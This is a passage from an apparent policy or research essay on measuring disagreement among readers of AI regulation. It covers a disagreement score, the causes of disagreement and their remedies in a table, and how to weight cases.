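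The researchers should still publish the result for each case, because guidelines can make some cases less clear. The guidelines on the definition of an AI system, for example, made it less certain that a credit score based on logistic regression counts as AI. If the share of readers who call such a score AI fell from 90% to 50%, the disagreement score for that case would rise from 0.36 to 1, but the average could improve if the guidelines made enough other cases clearer.

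### What agreement and disagreement can mean

Readers can agree completely on how a bad rule applies. In the invented example, nine out of ten readers thought the concrete wording permitted a recruitment tool tested only on applicants from one city. The Commission's 2021 proposal to require data to be "free of errors" might also have had a very low DELTA score, because almost everyone would have agreed that no large data set complied.

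Readers can also agree on a mistake. In the study by Vernie and Grabmair, two models made the same error about the rules on unfair contract terms, and the comparison did not reveal the error because it detects only differences.

Conversely, readers may disagree about a rule that has a definite answer. For example, a test of disagreement could give the product route a high score, although the difficulty that Schnitzer and colleagues observed there came mostly from complexity. Readers may also disagree because they want different outcomes, as a provider's lawyer and a trade union official might when interpreting "significant".

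The pattern of answers offers some clues about the cause:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists agree, but other readers do not | Complexity or ignorance of the law | An index, a checklist or training |
| Readers agree once they have more facts | Incomplete description of the case | Better documentation |
| Specialists form two confident camps over how a sentence fits together | Ambiguity | Redrafting or a court ruling |
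| Specialists remain unsure about borderline cases even with all the facts | Vagueness | A threshold, examples or a deliberate choice to leave the term open |

Giving readers more facts is an especially useful check because it separates vagueness from a lack of information. Dong and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and Zhang in which extra context reduced individual readers' uncertainty, while discussion reduced disagreement between people with different perspectives. Applying the same remedy to every case tended to reduce one problem but worsen the other.

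Researchers also have to decide which disagreements matter most. A simple average gives a case that arises once a decade the same weight as one that affects thousands of job applicants every week. Researchers could instead give more weight to cases that are common or could cause serious harm, but a company and a job applicant might choose very different weights.
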